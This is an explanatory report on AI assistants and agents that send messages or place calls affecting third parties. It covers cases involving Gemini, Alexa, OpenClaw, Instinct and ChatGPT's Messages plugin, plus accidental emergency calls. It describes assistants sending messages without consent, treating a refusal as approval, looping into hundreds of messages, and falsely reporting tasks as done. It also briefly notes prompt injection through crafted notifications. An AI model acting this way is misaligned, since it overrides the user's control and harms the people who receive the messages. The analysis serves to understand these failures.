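# AI assistants that act on third parties: unwanted messages, false reports and contact with authorities

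## What happens when an assistant acts on someone other than its user?

In January 2026, a user in South Korea wrote on an online forum that Gemini, Google's AI assistant, had texted a colleague at dawn with material from a conversation about an imaginary attempt to enter China illegally. According to The Korea Herald's *AI sent message without consent?*, Google replied that the user may have answered "yes" when Gemini asked whether to send the message.

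In this report, an AI assistant is an AI product that carries out a particular user's requests, often with access to their phone, accounts and contacts. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps, whether or not a user is watching. The colleague in South Korea was a third party, meaning someone who is affected by an action but neither gave the instruction nor operates the system. Voice assistants have placed calls and sent texts on command for more than a decade. Assistants built on large language models receive commands in open-ended conversations that can also contain drafts, jokes and hypotheticals, so the software has to distinguish the commands from the rest.

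### From a request to a sent message

When a user says "Tell Sam I'm running late", the language model inside the assistant cannot send the message by itself. Google's developer guide, *Function calling with the Gemini API*, describes the usual arrangement. The developer writes a list of functions, each with a name, a plain-language description and the parameters it needs. The application passes this list to the model with the user's request. The model returns either ordinary text or a tool call, a structured command that names a function and the values to put into it. For Sam, the call might name a function called "send_message", with "Sam" as the recipient and "I'm running late" as the text. The application runs the function and returns the result to the model, which writes a closing reply to the user. It is reasonable to infer that the Gemini app works the same way, but Google's consumer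 help pages describe it only from the user's side.

The model first has to recognise that it is being asked to send something. This is hard because people draft messages and send them in the same conversation. In an example from Google's *Send messages with the Gemini mobile app on Android*, a user asks for help with an anniversary message, then asks for it to be turned into a haiku, and finally says "Send it to [contact name]". Only that last request should cause the assistant to send anything. Requests to draft and requests to send can also be worded almost identically. Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities* lists "Reply saying sounds good" as a command to reply, but "Reply saying no, but in a nice way" as a command to draft a reply. *"아니 그걸 왜 보내!"…AI 문자 오발송 막으려면* (최, 2026), a South Korean news report, relays accounts, which come only from the users themselves,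 of asking just for advice about a message and finding that the assistant had sent it.

The assistant then has to choose a tool. "Tell" could mean a text, a WhatsApp message or a phone call. By default, Gemini uses whichever app it last used to message the same contact, which is sensible but can still send a private remark through the wrong channel. Google advises developers to keep at most 10 to 20 functions active, because a longer list raises the risk that the model picks the wrong one.

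The model must then fill in the details, and it often supplies values that the user never gave. In Google's developer guide, the request "Turn the lights down to a romantic level" produces a call that sets the brightness to 25 out of 100 and the colour to warm. Small differences in brightness hardly matter. But if the user's contacts include two Sams, the model has to ask which one to message or guess, and the one the user phones most often may not be the one waiting at the restaurant. The model may also add an apology, a reason or an arrival time to make the message polite, and Sam will assume that all of it came from the user.

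Before an app sends a message, the phone's operating system checks whether the app has the necessary permission, a standing grant to read certain data or use a certain function. The check doesn't cover the message's content or recipient, so an app with permission to send texts can send one to the wrong person without triggering a warning.

A confirmation step requires the user to approve the specific action, and it is the last point at which a person can catch the error. Google tells developers to check with the user before running any call with significant consequences, such as placing an order, but a developer might well decide that a text about lateness does not qualify. Even when the software asks, it can misread the answer. The South Korean user says that it treated an angry refusal as approval, but SBS's *AI가 멋대로 문자를 보냈다…에이전트 시대의 경고* reports Google's position that an objection alone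 does not send anything. People also approve things without reading them, and some designs make that easy. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* describes a "Confirm all" button beside the separate buttons for each task.

Even the assistant's final report to the user can be wrong. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* lists "Confirming a task is done when it's not" as a possible mistake. If the assistant wrongly reports that it told Sam about the delay, the user will not send a second message and Sam will keep waiting.

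### How a phone grants the access

The April 2026 version of Google's *Make calls with the Gemini mobile app on Android* describes an assistant that can call the user's contacts, businesses and phone numbers directly. The sample prompts range from "Call my voicemail" to "Call my district representative". Several are indirect, such as "I need to talk to [contacts name]. Can you call them?", so Google means the assistant to act on requests that aren't worded as commands. The samples also include "Can you call the nearest hospital", although Google tells users not to make emergency calls through Gemini. The page does not describe a confirmation step before an ordinary call.

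The settings below come from Google's help pages for calls, messages, notifications and screen automation.

| Setting | What it allows | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Connected app (Phone, Messages) | Gemini can use the phone's calling or messaging app | Works automatically, subject to the phone's permissions; the user can disconnect it |
| Phone permission | The Google app can place calls | Necessary for calls through the Phone app |
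| SMS permission | The Google app can send texts | Necessary for texts through the Messages app |
| Contacts and call logs | Gemini can find numbers stored on the device and pick the likelier person | Optional |
| Calls and messages without unlocking | Gemini can call and text from the lock screen | Separate from the switch for general answers |
| Notification access | Gemini can read incoming messages and reply to them | Google is releasing the feature gradually |
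| Screen automation | Gemini can read and operate other apps' screens | "Always allow", "Ask every time" or "Do not allow" |

To place a call through the Phone app, Gemini needs both a connection to that app and an Android permission, which are easy to confuse. Users manage the connection in Gemini under "Connected Apps", Google's name for the apps and services that Gemini can use. The phone and SMS permissions are part of Android and apply to the whole Google app. Google designed the Phone connection to work automatically, so a person who has granted the permission may have an assistant that can make calls even if they have never opened the Connected Apps settings.

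Turning off a setting or disconnecting an app can still leave Gemini able to contact other people. A cautious user might try to limit the assistant by turning off Keep Activity, the setting under which Google saves Gemini history. On Android phones, that removes most connected apps but leaves Phone, Messages and WhatsApp, which are for contacting other people, and Utilities, which controls the device. According to Google's help page for WhatsApp, replies to WhatsApp notifications go through a separate device-control connection, so a user who disconnects WhatsApp and wants to stop those replies as well must also check notification access.

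When a phone is locked, it may also be unclear who is speaking to the assistant. Android Authority reported that an option to call and text from a locked phone appeared in a test version of Google's app in December 2024 and was off by default. By February 2025, Google's *How your Gemini mobile app can help when your phone is locked* stated that users had to unlock the phone before Gemini would read their calendar, but not before it would text someone else if the relevant switch was on.

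Google is also building more general ways for assistants to act within apps, which *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) presented to Android developers. One of them, AppFunctions, lets an app declare actions that an assistant may use. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* gives "Send message" as an example and states that the calling software must hold a special permission. As of May 2026, Google was still testing the connection to Gemini privately with selected partners. AppFunctions usefully limits the assistant to the functions that the app's developer has chosen to offer.

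Screen automation needs no such cooperation from the developer. Gemini opens the app in a virtual phone environment on the device, reads the screen and taps the buttons, and it keeps working in the background if the user closes the chat. Google limits this beta feature to certain phones in the United States and South Korea and to selected apps for rides, food and groceries. Android's accessibility service gives software broader control of the same kind. Google built it for screen readers and similar aids, which read out the display and press buttons for disabled users, but other software can request the same access. An assistant with this access can in principle press "send" in an app whose developer never planned for assistants.

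### Why a sent message differs from a bad answer

A wrong answer on a screen can hurt someone else only if the user acts on it, and the user may doubt it, look it up or ignore it. A message sent by the assistant reaches Sam without that check, and he never agreed to deal with an AI system. The phone's owner controls every setting in the table. Sam has no setting that stops Gemini from writing to him, and he may not know that the user has one.

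The message also appears under the user's name, because it comes from their number and joins an existing conversation. A plain SMS has no field showing whether a person or a model wrote it, so Sam will hold the user responsible for its contents. If the text is an insult or a confession, the user has to persuade him afterwards that a machine sent it, and someone who regretted their own message might make the same claim.

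A message or call often can't be taken back. SMS has no recall function, and although some messaging apps let the sender delete a message, the recipient may already have read it. Even a call that rings once leaves a record on the other phone. Privacy is a less obvious problem. Google warns that messages created with Gemini are not protected by end-to-end encryption, which allows only the sender's and recipient's devices to read the text. This exposes Sam's side of the relationship too, although only the user chose to use the assistant.

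The harm from an unwanted message or false report depends on who receives it. A colleague who gets a strange text can accept an apology an hour later, but police may have already sent officers in response to a false report by then.

### Four causes of an unwanted action

Sam can receive the same unwanted text because the assistant misreads its user's intent, makes a mistaken judgement or takes too much initiative, or because an outsider manipulates it. Distinguishing these causes matters because a remedy for one may do little for another.

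Misread intent means that the system is wrong about what the user wants. For example, a user mutters "I suppose I should tell Sam I'm running late", and the assistant tells Sam. Or a user asks for help wording a message, and the assistant sends it. A clear question before sending can catch the error, provided the software interprets the answer correctly.

An assistant shows mistaken judgement when it understands what the user wants but is wrong about the facts or about how to do it. It messages the wrong Sam, or tells Sam that the user will miss dinner when the user is late for a meeting. Another example would be an assistant that was told to alert a relative in an emergency and mistook a film's soundtrack for a break-in. Asking such an assistant to follow its instructions more closely would not help, because it was already trying to follow them.

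An assistant shows excess initiative when it understands a request correctly but does more than it was asked. For example, a user asks it to tell Sam about a delay, and it also writes to the other guests and moves the booking. In *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence*, Google assures users that Gemini "only acts on your command", but Google's help page for screen automation lists "Completing a purchase or ordering something without your permission" among the things that could go wrong. The help page is the better guide to what users should expect, because the assurance describes how Google intends the product to behave. It is also hard to define in advance which actions a request covers. Someone who says "sort out dinner with Sam" presumably wants the assistant to write to Sam, and perhaps to the restaurant, but hasn't explicitly asked for either.

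In manipulation, unlike the other causes, somebody else wants the action to happen. The best-known method is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in an email, web page or message and the model treats it as instructions. Assistants that read notifications are exposed to this because strangers can write the messages they read. Researchers at the security company SafeBreach found that crafted notifications from apps such as WhatsApp and Slack could steer Gemini's voice assistant on Android, according to OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android* (2026). The entry, an AI-generated summary, describes unauthorised actions as a possible result, and Google has since patched the flaw. Sometimes an outsider can misuse an assistant without a hidden instruction. Cluley (2026), in *Google's Gemini lets strangers send messages from your locked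 Android phone*, described a flaw that let anyone holding a locked Android 16 phone use Gemini to send texts and WhatsApp messages without the PIN. Google was working on a fix in July 2026.

Sam cannot tell these causes apart, because each produces a text from a number he knows. Distinguishing them requires the full conversation and a record of the tool calls. The recipient has neither, and a user's screenshot may show only part of them. An incident can also have more than one cause, as when an assistant offers, unasked, to send a message and then misreads the reply.

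## Why do assistants send messages their users did not want sent?

Amazon explained a similar chain of errors in May 2018, years before large language models ran consumer assistants. An Echo, the company's smart speaker, had recorded a couple talking at home in Portland, Oregon, and sent the recording to a man in Seattle who worked for the husband. According to ABC13's *Amazon* (2018), an Associated Press story, the man thought someone had hacked their device, so he told them he had an audio file of them discussing hardwood floors. The wife, Danielle, called the incident "a total privacy invasion" in WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple’s conversation*, and said she would never plug the speaker in again.

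Amazon confirmed the recording and the sending, and gave this sequence of events:

1. The Echo woke up because a word in the background conversation sounded like "Alexa".
2. It interpreted the talk that followed as a request to send a message.
3. It asked aloud, "To whom?", and matched something in the conversation to a name in the contact list.
4. It repeated the name as a question and took another scrap of conversation to mean "right".

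By Amazon's account, the Echo did ask for confirmation, but it accepted an answer from people who were not talking to it. A spoken confirmation only protects users if they hear it, and the couple seem not to have noticed either of the Echo's questions.

Amazon called the string of events unlikely, but each error made the next one more likely. After the speaker asks "To whom?", it compares whatever it hears next with the contact list. When it then asks whether the name is right, it checks for a yes or a no, and ordinary talk is full of words like "right" and "OK". Suppose, to take invented numbers, that one accidental wake-up in 10,000 leads the speaker to detect a request to send a message. If it then detects a name one time in five, and a "right" one time in five, it will send a recording once in every 250,000 accidental wake-ups. If the three errors were independent and each had a 1-in-10,000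 chance, the figure would be one in a trillion.

Android Central's *An Amazon Echo sent someone's private conversation to one of their contacts* reported that Amazon was "evaluating options to make this case even less likely". An obvious option would be to treat an unclear answer as a no. The man in Seattle received the couple's actual voices, so he could tell at once that something had gone wrong, and he told Danielle to unplug all her Echo speakers. A written message in her name might not have alarmed him.

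### A refusal taken as approval

The message in the January 2026 case in South Korea also followed a confirmation question, this time in a conversation the user was having with the assistant deliberately. According to 최, Gemini turned the imaginary border crossing into a "declaration of smuggling into China" and offered to send it to the colleague. The user answered "아니 왜 보내 그걸 미쳤어?", roughly "No, why would you send that? Are you crazy?", and Gemini sent the text. Asia Business Daily's *I Never Sent That* quotes the user as saying it went out immediately after this reply.

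If the account is accurate, Gemini made two mistakes. It offered to send a message the user had not asked it to send, and then it misread the user's answer. Without the offer, it would have had no reason to treat the user's outburst as an answer.

Nobody has published an explanation of how Gemini could have taken those words for a yes. Korean grammar is at most part of the explanation, because a Korean speaker would understand the reply instantly and a modern language model usually would too. But the grammar does make the mistake a little easier to imagine. In casual Korean, the verb form "보내" can be a statement, a question or the command "send", depending on context. The user's reply includes "보내 그걸", which on its own would mean "send it". The opening word, "아니", means "no", but Koreans also use it to express surprise, much as an English speaker might begin with "wait". The reply contains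 no explicit "don't send".

News outlets reported Google's reply differently. According to The Korea Herald, Google said the user answered "yes" to Gemini's question. According to Asia Business Daily, Google said the user selected "Yes" on a confirmation screen. The difference matters for working out which step failed. If Gemini accepted free-text answers, it had to interpret the user's reply and could have misread it, so the user's version is quite plausible. If Gemini showed a button and acted only on that, it ignored the angry reply instead of misreading it, and the most likely explanation is an accidental tap on a phone in the early morning.

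In both versions of its reply, Google says what the user "may have" done without confirming that it happened. Records of the conversation and the tool call would settle whether it did, but the news reports contain neither, and they do not mention Google examining this user's history. The date of the post is also uncertain. 최 gives 29 January, a Thursday, while The Korea Herald says it was a Friday.

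Other Android users came forward after the story spread. Asia Business Daily reported that one user said Gemini tried to call South Korea's National Human Rights Commission in the middle of a conversation, and another said they asked for advice about a crush and Gemini "tried to send a message directly to that person". If Gemini showed these users a draft or a call screen and they cancelled it, the assistant misjudged what they wanted but the confirmation step worked. Some of the people in The Korea Herald's report, however, describe messages that did go out. No outside party has checked any of these accounts, and people are more likely to reinterpret their own odd experiences to fit a complaint that has been widely shared.

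최 traces the accident to Gemini's connected apps and advises users to switch off connections they do not need. Doing so would have prevented the text, but the connection explains only why Gemini was able to send it. Many people keep the connection on because they want to send texts by voice, and they have to rely on the assistant's judgement about when to send.

### Runaway sending

The Echo and Gemini cases each involved one message, but Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, says that OpenClaw sent more than 500. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run themselves and instruct through messaging apps. Boyd began experimenting with it at the end of January 2026 and first used it to send himself a news digest at 5.30 every morning. After he gave it access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service, it bombarded him and his wife with messages and also wrote to random contacts,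 according to *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents*, a Bloomberg story reprinted by The Star.

The number of messages comes from Boyd, who called OpenClaw "half-baked" and changed its code to make it safer. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, replied that the project and its security were unfinished and that he meant it for technically skilled people who understood the risks. He said the main security breaches came from users who had not read the guidelines. He denied that he had released it too early, saying he had developed it in public from the start. His reply is a weak answer to Boyd, who is a software engineer and so belongs to the intended audience. Neither man gave a technical cause for the messages.

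OpenClaw's design suggests some possible causes. Most assistants act when their user speaks to them, but OpenClaw can also start working without a new instruction. By default, it reads a checklist every 30 minutes and decides whether anything on it requires action, according to United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine*. Incoming messages and other outside events can also trigger it. Such an agent can get into a loop in which each message it sends prompts it to send another.

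An agent can get stuck sending repeated messages in several ways. It may send a message from its owner's account, see that message appear in the conversation, and answer it as though somebody else had written it. It may exchange replies with another automatic system, such as an out-of-office responder. It may also send a message successfully but receive an error from the messaging app, conclude that the message failed and try again. Even a person asking it to stop can prolong a loop if the agent answers every request with an apology. Each message may be a reasonable response to what the agent has just received, and the phone or computer won't block them because the permission to send messages doesn't limit how many the agent can send.

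Boyd's 500 messages more likely came from a loop in which the agent reacted to its own messages than from a timer that sent one message every 30 minutes. The timer would send 48 messages a day and need more than ten days to reach 500, but Boyd started at the end of January and Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) appeared on 4 February. A loop that sent one message every ten seconds would reach 500 in less than an hour and a half. An agent that sent several messages each time the timer ran would also fit these dates.

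The messages to random contacts may have another cause. OpenClaw's documentation for iMessage describes a security measure called pairing, which stops strangers from giving the agent orders. When someone the owner has not approved writes to the agent, the software replies with a code and ignores that person's messages until the owner approves the code. But if the owner connects the agent to a personal account, every friend and relative who writes to that account is an unapproved sender, and the software may send each of them a code they don't understand. Nobody has shown that Boyd's contacts received these codes, and pairing would not explain messages to people who had not written to him first.

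Another user describes almost exactly this in a post on Boxmining. He had moved his OpenClaw agent from WhatsApp to Discord and unlinked his phone number. While he slept, the agent tried to restore the WhatsApp connection, and every message from his girlfriend set off a pairing request. She woke up to a series of odd automated texts. He believed he had disconnected the agent from WhatsApp, but it could still reach the service. The post is one person's account, but the specific mechanism it describes matches the software's documented behaviour.

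Nothing in Boyd's account suggests an attack, although security researchers who commented on the case concentrated on attackers. Kasimir Schulz of the security company HiddenLayer pointed out that OpenClaw is an attractive target because it can read private data, communicate with the outside world and receive untrusted content. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, said of such assistants in general, "We don't understand why they do what they do". That is a fair comment on a model's choices, but sending a message is an ordinary software operation that leaves a trace. Someone with a log of what started each of the 500 messages could probably find the cause within minutes.

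Whatever the cause, OpenClaw had no effective check on messages before it sent them. If it had needed Boyd's approval for each message, he would have noticed the problem by the third one. A simple hourly limit on messages would also have contained the problem, even with the same model.

### One email, sent without asking

Katie Jacobs Stanton, the founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, reported a much smaller failure in August 2026. She was trying Instinct, a personal assistant that its developer, Spear Street Technology, had opened only to selected users. It sent an email from her account without checking with her first. The email was innocuous, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026), but Stanton said the incident had broken her trust, and she disconnected the assistant from her email.

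Instinct sent the email without asking Stanton to confirm it. The brief account in the database does not make clear whether it also misjudged what she wanted. She may have given it a task that plausibly involved writing to someone, in which case the email was a reasonable next step and adding a confirmation step would be enough. Or she may have asked for nothing of the kind. Spear Street would then also have to change when the assistant decides to write to people, or users would have to keep rejecting emails they never wanted.

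Spear Street later said that it was taking its early users' security concerns seriously and had changed its product to prevent some actions. The database's summary includes no confirmation from the company of Stanton's email in particular. Still, by making those changes, the company implicitly admitted that the product could take such actions, so her account has more support than that of the Korean user, whose version Google contradicted.

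The story was exaggerated as it passed from one database to another. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news about AI systems. Its *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026) changes Stanton's single email to "emails" and describes the assistant as "accessing inboxes after access was revoked". The AI Incident Database describes a related case more carefully, listing another early user's report that Instinct had summarised emails it had retained after the user disconnected it from Google. Keeping copies of old emails is a privacy problem, but it doesn't let an assistant send anything from an account it can no longer enter, whereas an assistant that still has access might be able to.

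### A disputed flaw in ChatGPT's Messages plugin

On 20 August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search, draft and send texts through the Messages app on a Mac. The same OECD monitor recorded it as an incident a day later. OECD's *ChatGPT Integration on Mac Sends iMessages Without User Consent* (2026), which is also machine-written, attributes the incident to a "security flaw" that lets ChatGPT send messages without approval. It does not identify anyone who received such a message.

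OpenAI says ChatGPT normally asks the user to approve both the message and its recipients before sending anything, according to Business Standard's *ChatGPT Apple Messages Plugin*. Users can turn this off for a particular conversation by choosing "Always allow sending to this chat". OpenAI warns that this removes their last chance to review a message, and recommends keeping the approval for conversations that might contain misleading or untrusted instructions. The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* reports that OpenAI expects people to leave the approval on.

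The claim of a flaw may come from a known issue in OpenAI's guide to the plugin, which KNTS, in *ChatGPT can now read and send your Apple Messages on Mac*, summarises as "full-access tasks may not show the send confirmation". Full access appears to mean that the user has let ChatGPT carry out a task with few interruptions. The missing confirmation could mean either that ChatGPT sends the message without asking, or that the message is never sent because the user has no chance to approve it. A well-designed confirmation step would keep the message in draft until the user approved it, so the bug would be a nuisance to the user but harmless to everyone else.

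There is therefore little evidence for the claim at present. OpenAI's statements to Sataua (2026), in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*, concern how ChatGPT reads messages, so they don't settle it either. The company said the plugin works locally by default and reads conversations only when a user asks for something that requires them. The experts Sataua interviewed were also mainly worried about reading, and about the other people in those conversations, who have no say in whether ChatGPT can search what they wrote.

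Even if the plugin has no such flaw, it depends heavily on a single check. According to OpenAI, the plugin uses existing features of macOS, the Mac's operating system, rather than a connection Apple built for it. The user grants permission to automate apps during setup, and macOS doesn't then require approval for each message. ChatGPT handles that approval instead. If a bug or a careless choice removes it, nothing else on the computer is likely to check whether the user meant to send the message.

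The "always allow" option also changes what the user is agreeing to. KNTS reports that one request OpenAI suggests is to check the calendar and reply to someone with a few free times for dinner. If the user approves each message, they can see which evenings ChatGPT has offered and whether it has mentioned a medical appointment as the reason for avoiding Tuesday. With automatic sending, they have approved all future replies in that conversation after seeing only the past ones. After reading a dozen harmless messages about dinner, a user may well decide that checking is a waste of time, and the next request in the same conversation might concern money or a family quarrel. If something then goes wrong, OpenAI could correctly point out that the user had authorised automatic sending, even though the user never wanted that message sent.

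### Why these cases do not show how common the problem is

최 describes messages of this kind as frequent, but the evidence is a handful of users' stories. Estimating a rate requires knowing how many messages assistants send and how many of those their users did not want, and nobody outside the companies has these numbers. If assistants send ten million messages a day, there would be ten unwanted messages a day at a rate of one in a million and 10,000 at a rate of one in a thousand. Either rate could produce just a few alarming press stories a year, because most of the 10,000 would be too dull for anyone to report.

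Users don't always find out about unwanted messages. The couple in Portland learned about the recording because its recipient called them. The man who had disconnected his agent from WhatsApp learned about the texts after his girlfriend had received them. If the recipient of an odd message says nothing, or assumes that the sender was tired or rude, the user may never discover it. This biases the known cases towards messages strange enough for somebody to ask about. A wrongly sent "Sounds good, see you then" would probably go unnoticed.

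At the same time, press coverage can make one event look like many. The Korean post appeared in several newspapers, and Bloomberg's story about Boyd ran in other publications under different headlines, so a count of articles would include both events repeatedly. Databases don't solve this problem, because they rely on the same coverage and use their own definitions of harm. The OECD monitor classed Instinct's email as a "hazard", on the ground that no harm had yet occurred, although Stanton says that the email went out. It classed the ChatGPT plugin as an "incident", although it named no message that anyone had received. A count of the monitor's incidents would therefore include the plugin case, which is doubtful, and omit the email, which is better supported.

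The people in these stories are also unusual. Boyd is an engineer who installed experimental software, and Stanton was an early tester of an unreleased product. Their experiences may overstate the risk to someone using a finished assistant with default settings. They may also understate it, because an engineer can read and repair the code, while most people would not know why their phone was messaging their relatives.

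Even an accurate rate would need a baseline. People text the wrong person, press "reply all" and call strangers by accident without AI. An assistant that always showed the recipient's name before sending might prevent more of these mistakes than it caused. To find out, a company would have to publish how many messages its assistant sent and how often users cancelled, deleted or complained about them, and compare these figures with those for messages the same users wrote by hand.

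## Can an assistant call the emergency services by mistake?

People outside the companies can't count the unwanted texts that assistants send, but emergency services count the calls they receive. In 2023 they recorded a surge of accidental calls from Android phones. No language model was involved; officials blamed Emergency SOS, a feature that dials the local emergency number when someone quickly presses the power button five times.

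### The Emergency SOS calls of 2023

Emergency SOS first appeared in 2021, and updates then brought it to many more phones. By default, the phone counted down for five seconds and placed the call unless the user cancelled it, which the user was unlikely to do if the phone was in a bag.

In June 2023 Keith Ellison, Minnesota's attorney general, wrote to the chief executive of Google's parent company to demand a fix for accidental 911 calls from Android phones. Minneapolis was receiving thousands of additional accidental calls a month and Anoka County hundreds a day, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison urges Google to resolve issue* (2023). In Otter Tail County, accidental calls had doubled in a year. A phone in a motorcycle's saddlebag repeatedly called 911 while its owner rode along unaware, according to Ellison's letter and CBS News' *An Android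 update is causing "thousands" of false calls to 911* (2023).

Dorset Police received 3,067 accidental calls to 999, the British emergency number, in May 2023, compared with 1,450 in May 2022. According to Dorset Police's *Police ask 999 callers to stay on the line* (2023), these made up a fifth of all its 999 calls. At about 20 minutes each, they took more than 1,000 hours of staff time, equivalent to four extra people working an eight-hour shift every day. Devon and Cornwall Police also estimated that each call took 20 minutes, and told the BBC that they had received 169 silent calls in the first 19 hours of one Sunday, or about one every seven minutes.

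The 20-minute estimate may be high. Humberside Police say that checking an abandoned call takes between ten seconds and ten minutes. Even at ten minutes each, Dorset's calls would have taken more than 500 hours. The Android update could have caused about 1,600 of them at most, because the force had 1,450 such calls the year before. Its figures also include calls made by children playing with phones.

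Control rooms can't save this time by ignoring silent calls, because operators can't tell at first which ones are accidental. Dorset's total leaves out 79 incidents that month in which staff were concerned for the caller's welfare, for example because of domestic abuse. That is about one for every 40 accidental calls.

Google initially told the BBC that phone makers offering Emergency SOS were responsible for managing how it worked, and that it was giving them guidance, according to BBC's *Police warn Android phone users over 999 call feature*. It advised users who still had trouble to switch the feature off for a couple of days. Samsung's *How to turn off Emergency SOS on your Galaxy phone* explains that on some of its phones, after a June 2023 update, users could stop the automatic call only by replacing the emergency number with a null number, which also disables the shortcut in a real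 emergency.

By October 2023 Google had changed its own default so that the user had to hold a finger on the screen for three seconds to place the call, 9to5Google reported. People can turn this step off, according to Tom's Guide's *Google just made an important Android phone change*. In 2025 Google added the same step to its Pixel Watch, where the confirmation screen closes after 20 seconds if nobody touches it (9to5Google, 2025).

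Crash detection has to infer whether there is an emergency, whereas Emergency SOS only has to recognise a gesture. Google offers crash detection on the Pixel 4a and later phones, which use their sensors to work out whether a car has crashed and can call for help if the driver doesn't respond. An assistant that draws conclusions from a conversation also has to infer whether there is an emergency.

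### Did Gemini dial 911 during a role-play?

In *Notice*, the Reddit user caveman1100011 (2025) claimed that Gemini tried to call 911 at about 2 a.m. on 12 October 2025. The user was typing out a simulated dispute with Gemini, and the story had reached the theft of a truck. Gemini repeatedly urged the user to call 911, and the user refused with "no I'm OK". The phone then began to dial. The user says they cancelled the call in about two seconds, before it connected. When the user complained, Gemini first replied that it could not take actions.

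According to the user, the model decided to use its calling tool, and the Google app, which has the phone permission, placed the call. The user also says that the app marked the call as an emergency, which let it skip the approval Android normally requires.

The first part is plausible, because an ordinary tool call without a confirmation step would be enough to make the phone dial.

The second part is much weaker. Android treats any call to an emergency number as an emergency call, even one dialed by hand, so the flag is very little evidence of who chose the number. The user also misdescribes ACTION_CALL, Android's standard command for placing a call, as normally requiring confirmation. It lets an app with the phone permission call directly, but Android bars ordinary apps from using it for emergency numbers. If Gemini did dial 911, the useful question for Google is whether its own app has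 a privilege that other apps lack.

The post also contains contradictions. It describes the phone queuing an ACTION_CALL command, then states that the logs contain no trace of one. According to the post, Gemini drafted an email about the incident without being asked "about 8 hours" after the call, but the times given are almost 20 hours apart. These contradictions are a good reason to distrust the technical explanation, though people make such mistakes when describing real events too.

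The user put the logs online with a cryptographic hash, a code computed from the file's contents. The hash can show that nobody has edited the logs since the user computed it, but not that they were genuine to begin with. The "independent validation" came from Claude and Grok, two other chatbots that couldn't inspect the phone or Google's records.

According to the same post, there had been at least five similar reports since June 2025. In one, Gemini supposedly dialled 112, the European emergency number, after a joke about "shooting" a friend. The user also cites complaints from emergency dispatchers. A dispatcher would be a better witness than most because the call centre keeps a record of the call, but usually has only the caller's word that Gemini placed it.

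OffSeq's *Notice*, an entry in the security company's threat database, reports no new test, so it doesn't confirm the flaw. It calls the flaw critical, describes the problem as systemic and lists ten affected European countries. OffSeq added the post to its database within about ten minutes of its publication, and an AI system finished the analysis 21 seconds later. The entry also merges two contradictory accounts of ACTION_CALL into one, which makes the story look more solid than it was.

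Google has made no known public reply to these claims, and nobody has published an independent test. A laboratory could run one safely by connecting a phone to a private network that sends 911 calls to a dummy line, then repeating hypothetical conversations about crimes and illnesses several hundred times. Until somebody does, the claim that Gemini has called emergency services without being asked remains plausible but unconfirmed.

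Google's advice not to make emergency calls through Gemini is sensible for someone who wants to make a call, but it doesn't help a user whose assistant starts one without being asked.

### Calls that never reach help

In September 2026, drivers complained of the opposite problem with Gemini in Android Auto, which shows a phone's functions on a car's screen. Tom's Guide's *« L’Assistant était tellement meilleur »* relays a Reddit user's account of asking Gemini twice in one week to call 911 to report an accident. Gemini said it was calling, but nothing connected and no error appeared. When the user asked why, Gemini replied that it couldn't make calls from Android Auto.

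AutoSpies reports that several other people in the thread had the same problem. Both articles rely on that one thread, and Google is not known to have replied to it. These reports are much the same kind of evidence as the claims about unwanted 911 calls, but they describe a more ordinary fault. Another driver had the same trouble calling their wife, which suggests that Gemini was failing to place calls in general, though the failure mattered most for calls to 911.

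Google has confirmed related faults. In June 2026 it fixed a bug that stopped Gemini from making calls in Android Auto and on phones, according to Android Authority. That bug produced an error message, so the user knew to try something else. Without an error message, someone who hears "Calling 911" after a crash may wait for a while before realising that nobody has answered.

In 2021, Google admitted that Google Assistant, Gemini's predecessor, had stopped calling emergency services in some cars with built-in Google software. 9to5Google's *Google fixes Assistant unable to make emergency calls via voice* (2021) reports that the cars' own dialling app still worked. But voice calling is most useful when a driver is trapped or injured and may be unable to reach the screen.

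Google's instructions also conflict. Its *Chat with Gemini in your car* lists calls and texts first among the things Gemini can do for a driver, and suggests saying "Hey Google, call Mom". Someone who does this every day will naturally say "call 911" after a crash, and probably hasn't read the help page that advises against it. Going back to the older Google Assistant is also becoming harder, because Google began withdrawing it from phones on 4 September 2026, according to Engadget's *This Android Auto problem is affecting calls on foldable phones* (2026). The article describes people whose folding phones could not place calls through Android Auto while closed. One of them had solved the problem by returning to Google Assistant.

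Sometimes a call connects but reaches the wrong place. In 2019, dispatchers at Injury Care EMS, a private ambulance company in Boise, Idaho, noticed that they were getting several calls a week from people with medical emergencies. One woman called at around 4 a.m. because her boyfriend had drunk too much and was unresponsive. The company moved patients between hospitals and nursing homes, so its staff could only tell her to hang up and dial 911.

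The dispatchers suspected Android's voice commands. Dutton reported in *Idahoans are asking Android phones to call an ambulance* that some Android phones responded to "call an ambulance" with a list of ambulance companies, and Injury Care came first in the Boise area. Apple's Siri began dialling 911 and gave the user a chance to cancel. Google replied that the supported command was "Hey Google, call 911" and that it didn't encourage the other one. This was a poor answer, because a panicked person won't remember which wording a company supports. Similar confusion is still possible with Gemini, whose help page suggests asking for "the nearest hospital". Injury Care couldn't send an ambulance, and a hospital's switchboard may not be able to either.

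### Why fixing one error can worsen the other

Software that detects emergencies has to rely on uncertain signs, such as five button presses, a sudden stop or a sentence about a stolen truck. Its designers decide how strong those signs must be before the phone calls anyone. Requiring stronger signs will reduce false calls, but the phone will also miss more people who need help.

Designers also have to decide what happens when nobody answers a question on the phone. Google's older version of Emergency SOS placed the call if there was no answer, but the newer version does not.

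| Situation after the trigger | Phone calls unless the user cancels | Phone calls only if the user confirms |
|---|---|---|
| The phone is in a saddlebag | False call | No call |
| The user pressed the button by accident and is looking at the screen | No call if the user cancels in time | No call |
| The user has collapsed | Call goes through | No call |
| The user is awake but can't hold a finger on the screen | Call goes through | No call |

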